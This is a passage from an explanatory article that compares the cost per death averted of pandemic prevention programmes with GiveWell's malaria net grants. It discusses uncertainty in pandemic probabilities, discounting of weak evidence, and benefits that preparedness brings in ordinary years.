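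Other published estimates of returns have similar gaps. The *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* quotes an estimate that preventing pandemics would cost $10.3 to $11.5 billion a year and managing them $30.1 billion, and calls this a threefold advantage for prevention. But prevention is the better choice only if it averts as much harm as management does. The review also lists returns of roughly 10 to 1 for prevention at the source, citing modelling and comparisons of past outbreak costs as evidence.

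A more candid approach is to ask how well a programme would have to work to justify its cost. *Infection threat shapes our social instincts* cites a 2020 calculation by Dobson and colleagues that prevention costing up to $31 billion a year would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of another pandemic in the next year by about a quarter. If a pandemic like COVID-19 causes $11.5 trillion in losses, a programme costing $31 billion a year has to lower the yearly chance by 0.27 percentage points to break even. That is about a quarter of the risk if the yearly chance is 1%, but only about a ninth if it is 2.5%.

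The ranking also depends on who is choosing. *Global health 2050* notes that finance ministers in poorer countries have little reason to pay for surveillance that mostly protects people elsewhere. If a programme saves 5,000 lives a year worldwide and the country that runs it has 1% of the world's population, only about 50 of those lives may be saved in that country. Malaria nets could easily rank first for that country even if surveillance ranks first for the world.

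### What malaria nets achieve

In May 2026, GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, approved its largest grant so far. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the $276 million will buy 92 million insecticide-treated nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and pay part of the cost of distributing them. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

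An earlier review, GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), gives a range of $3,000 to $8,000 per death averted, depending on the country. Its example for Uganda shows where such a figure comes from:

1. A donation of $1 million puts about 45,000 children under five under a net, at $22.15 each.
2. Each net gives about two years of protection, which makes 90,000 child-years.
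3. Without nets, malaria and its complications would kill 0.64% of these children a year, or about 580 in all.
4. Nets prevent 51% of those deaths, or about 290.

That is one death averted per $3,400. Some of the money only replaces what other funders would have spent, and after adjusting for this, GiveWell estimates about $5,000 per death averted.

The $20 billion spillover programme looks expensive compared with these figures. Even if it prevented all 3.3 million expected deaths, it would cost about $6,100 per death averted. If it prevented a more believable 10%, it would cost about $61,000 per death. Bernstein and colleagues would point to other benefits that could be large, including lower carbon emissions from saved forests and smaller economic losses. Nets have other benefits too, since they mostly save young children, and GiveWell gives the death of a child under five about 1.6 times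 the weight of a later death.

However, the comparison holds only for modest sums. At $4,100 per death averted, $20 billion would avert 4.9 million malaria deaths a year, about eight times as many as occur. The remaining deaths would become much harder to prevent long before spending reached $20 billion.

It is also unfair to judge the whole spillover programme by its most expensive part, closing China's wildlife farms, which accounts for most of the cost. Early detection and control in 31 countries would cost about $248 million a year. To be as cost-effective as the nets, it would need to avert 60,000 deaths, or 1.8% of the 3.3 million, which is a far more plausible target than the one for the whole programme.

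### Why the evidence differs in quality

Malaria deaths are common enough to count. In the areas that the new grant covers, GiveWell estimates that malaria would kill 0.88% of young children a year without nets. Suppose researchers gave nets to 10,000 children and followed 10,000 others who had none. If nets halve the risk, they would expect 44 deaths in one group and 88 in the other after a single year, a gap that chance would rarely produce. (Real trials usually assign whole villages, so they need more children.)

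If a preparedness programme lowered the yearly chance of a severe pandemic from 2.5% to 2.25%, the expected number per century would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. Detecting this difference with reasonable confidence would take about 30,000 years of observing one world with the programme and another without it. Researchers can measure intermediate steps, such as how quickly a laboratory identifies a virus, but they need a model to estimate from these how many pandemic deaths the programme would avert.

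The estimates for nets are partly modelled too. Trials inform the fourth step of the Uganda calculation, and GiveWell's central range for that step is narrow, from 45% to 58%. The death rate without nets comes from a statistical model, plus an assumption about deaths that malaria causes indirectly, and its range is proportionally wider, from 0.3% to 0.9%. As in the pandemic estimates, the most uncertain input is the death rate without action, though the uncertainty is much smaller for nets, the best-measured programme.

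GiveWell tried to check its predictions about malaria nets against a recent household survey in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how GiveWell's analysts used differences in when provinces held their net campaigns, with details in *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"*. Children born in the year after a campaign had 16% lower mortality than those born just before it, close to the maximum of about 14% implied by GiveWell's model. But the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so this result alone could be chance. The case for nets is strong because the survey agrees with earlier randomised trials, which pandemic preparedness lacks.

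### Discounting and shared capacity

Ministries have good reason to mark down estimates that rest on weak evidence, even if the people who made them were honest and careful. A ministry that compares 20 programmes and picks the one with the highest estimated return will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. This problem is worse when the estimates are rougher, so a programme whose high return comes only from a model is more likely to fall short of its estimate than one with a similar return from trials.

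GiveWell discounts weak evidence in its calculation for malaria nets. Two studies of past malaria eradication campaigns suggest that children who avoid malaria earn more as adults. GiveWell doubts the quality of this evidence and cuts the estimated effect by 70%. Higher incomes still make up 32% of the modelled benefits in Uganda. Without the discount, about 60% of the benefits would rest on this evidence, which is the weakest in the calculation.

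A 70% discount reduces the deaths averted for hazard B from 5,000 to 1,500, which is still more than the 1,000 for hazard A. At 80% the two are equal, and at 90% A ranks higher. No formula gives the right discount, and GiveWell's 70% is a judgement. But ignoring unmeasured benefits amounts to a 100% discount, which is surely wrong for pandemics because it would mean never preparing for anything too rare to study in a trial.

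Supporters of preparedness also reply that much of the capacity saves lives in ordinary years. A hospital with a reliable oxygen supply can treat pneumonia every winter, and a laboratory that can identify a new virus can also test for known ones. *Global health 2050* recommends a package of emergency care, including oxygen, for everyday use and expects it to save lives in a pandemic surge. *Infectious disease and economics* advises countries to strengthen systems that work against several hazards, though it notes that data on the economic impact of outbreaks are patchy. *A generalizable one health framework for the control of zoonotic diseases* cites research that found economic benefits from controlling the endemic zoonoses brucellosis, rabies and salmonellosis.

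Suppose the $1 billion for hazard B also prevents 800 deaths a year from ordinary infections. Even after a 90% discount on the pandemic benefit, the total is 500 + 800 = 1,300 deaths prevented a year, and B is ahead of A again. The 800 is the more reliable estimate because researchers could check it within a few years.

This reply works much better for some measures than for others. Oxygen and laboratories are useful every week, but a stockpile of vaccine against one strain of bird influenza is useful only if that strain spreads. A programme justified mainly by its ordinary benefits also has to compete with bed nets and other ordinary health care on the same terms.

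### A tenfold error in probability

Madhav and colleagues point out that better surveillance, laboratories and vaccine production might bring only modest benefits for their cost if severe pandemics come once a century, but could be very cost-effective if they come much more often. The early-detection programme shows how much this matters. Assume, purely for illustration, that its $248 million a year would cut expected pandemic deaths by 5%:

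| Expected annual deaths | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million (Bernstein and colleagues) | 165,000 | $1,500 |
| 2.5 million (Madhav and colleagues) | 125,000 | $2,000 |
| 720,000 (Fan and colleagues) | 36,000 | $6,900 |
| 400,000 (Bernstein and colleagues, without 1918) | 20,000 | $12,400 |
| 250,000 (a tenth of Madhav and colleagues' figure) | 12,500 | $19,800 |

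Nets cost about $4,100 per death averted. Early detection costs half as much if Madhav and colleagues are right, but nearly five times as much if pandemics of every size are ten times rarer than they estimate. A smaller error could also reverse the ranking, which changes at about 1.2 million expected pandemic deaths a year, a figure between two published estimates.

An error in the assumed 5% has the same effect. If early detection averts only 0.5% of 2.5 million expected deaths, the cost per death averted is again $19,800. The cost per death averted with nets is also uncertain, but less so. GiveWell's central range for the new grant's overall cost-effectiveness runs from about a third of its best guess to 1.3 times it. If the cost per death averted changed in inverse proportion, it would range from roughly $3,200 to $12,000.

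The pandemic figure is also more likely to be too high than too low. If it were a tenfold underestimate, pandemics would kill 25 million people a year on average, which is very hard to reconcile with the past century. A tenfold overestimate is unlikely but much easier to imagine, since removing the 1918 influenza from Bernstein and colleagues' data cuts their average by a factor of eight. This is a further reason to discount the modelled benefit somewhat.

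The ranking would depend less on these assumptions if early detection also saved many lives in years without a pandemic. If pandemics are ten times rarer than Madhav and colleagues estimate, early detection would need to prevent about 48,000 deaths a year from other causes to match the nets.
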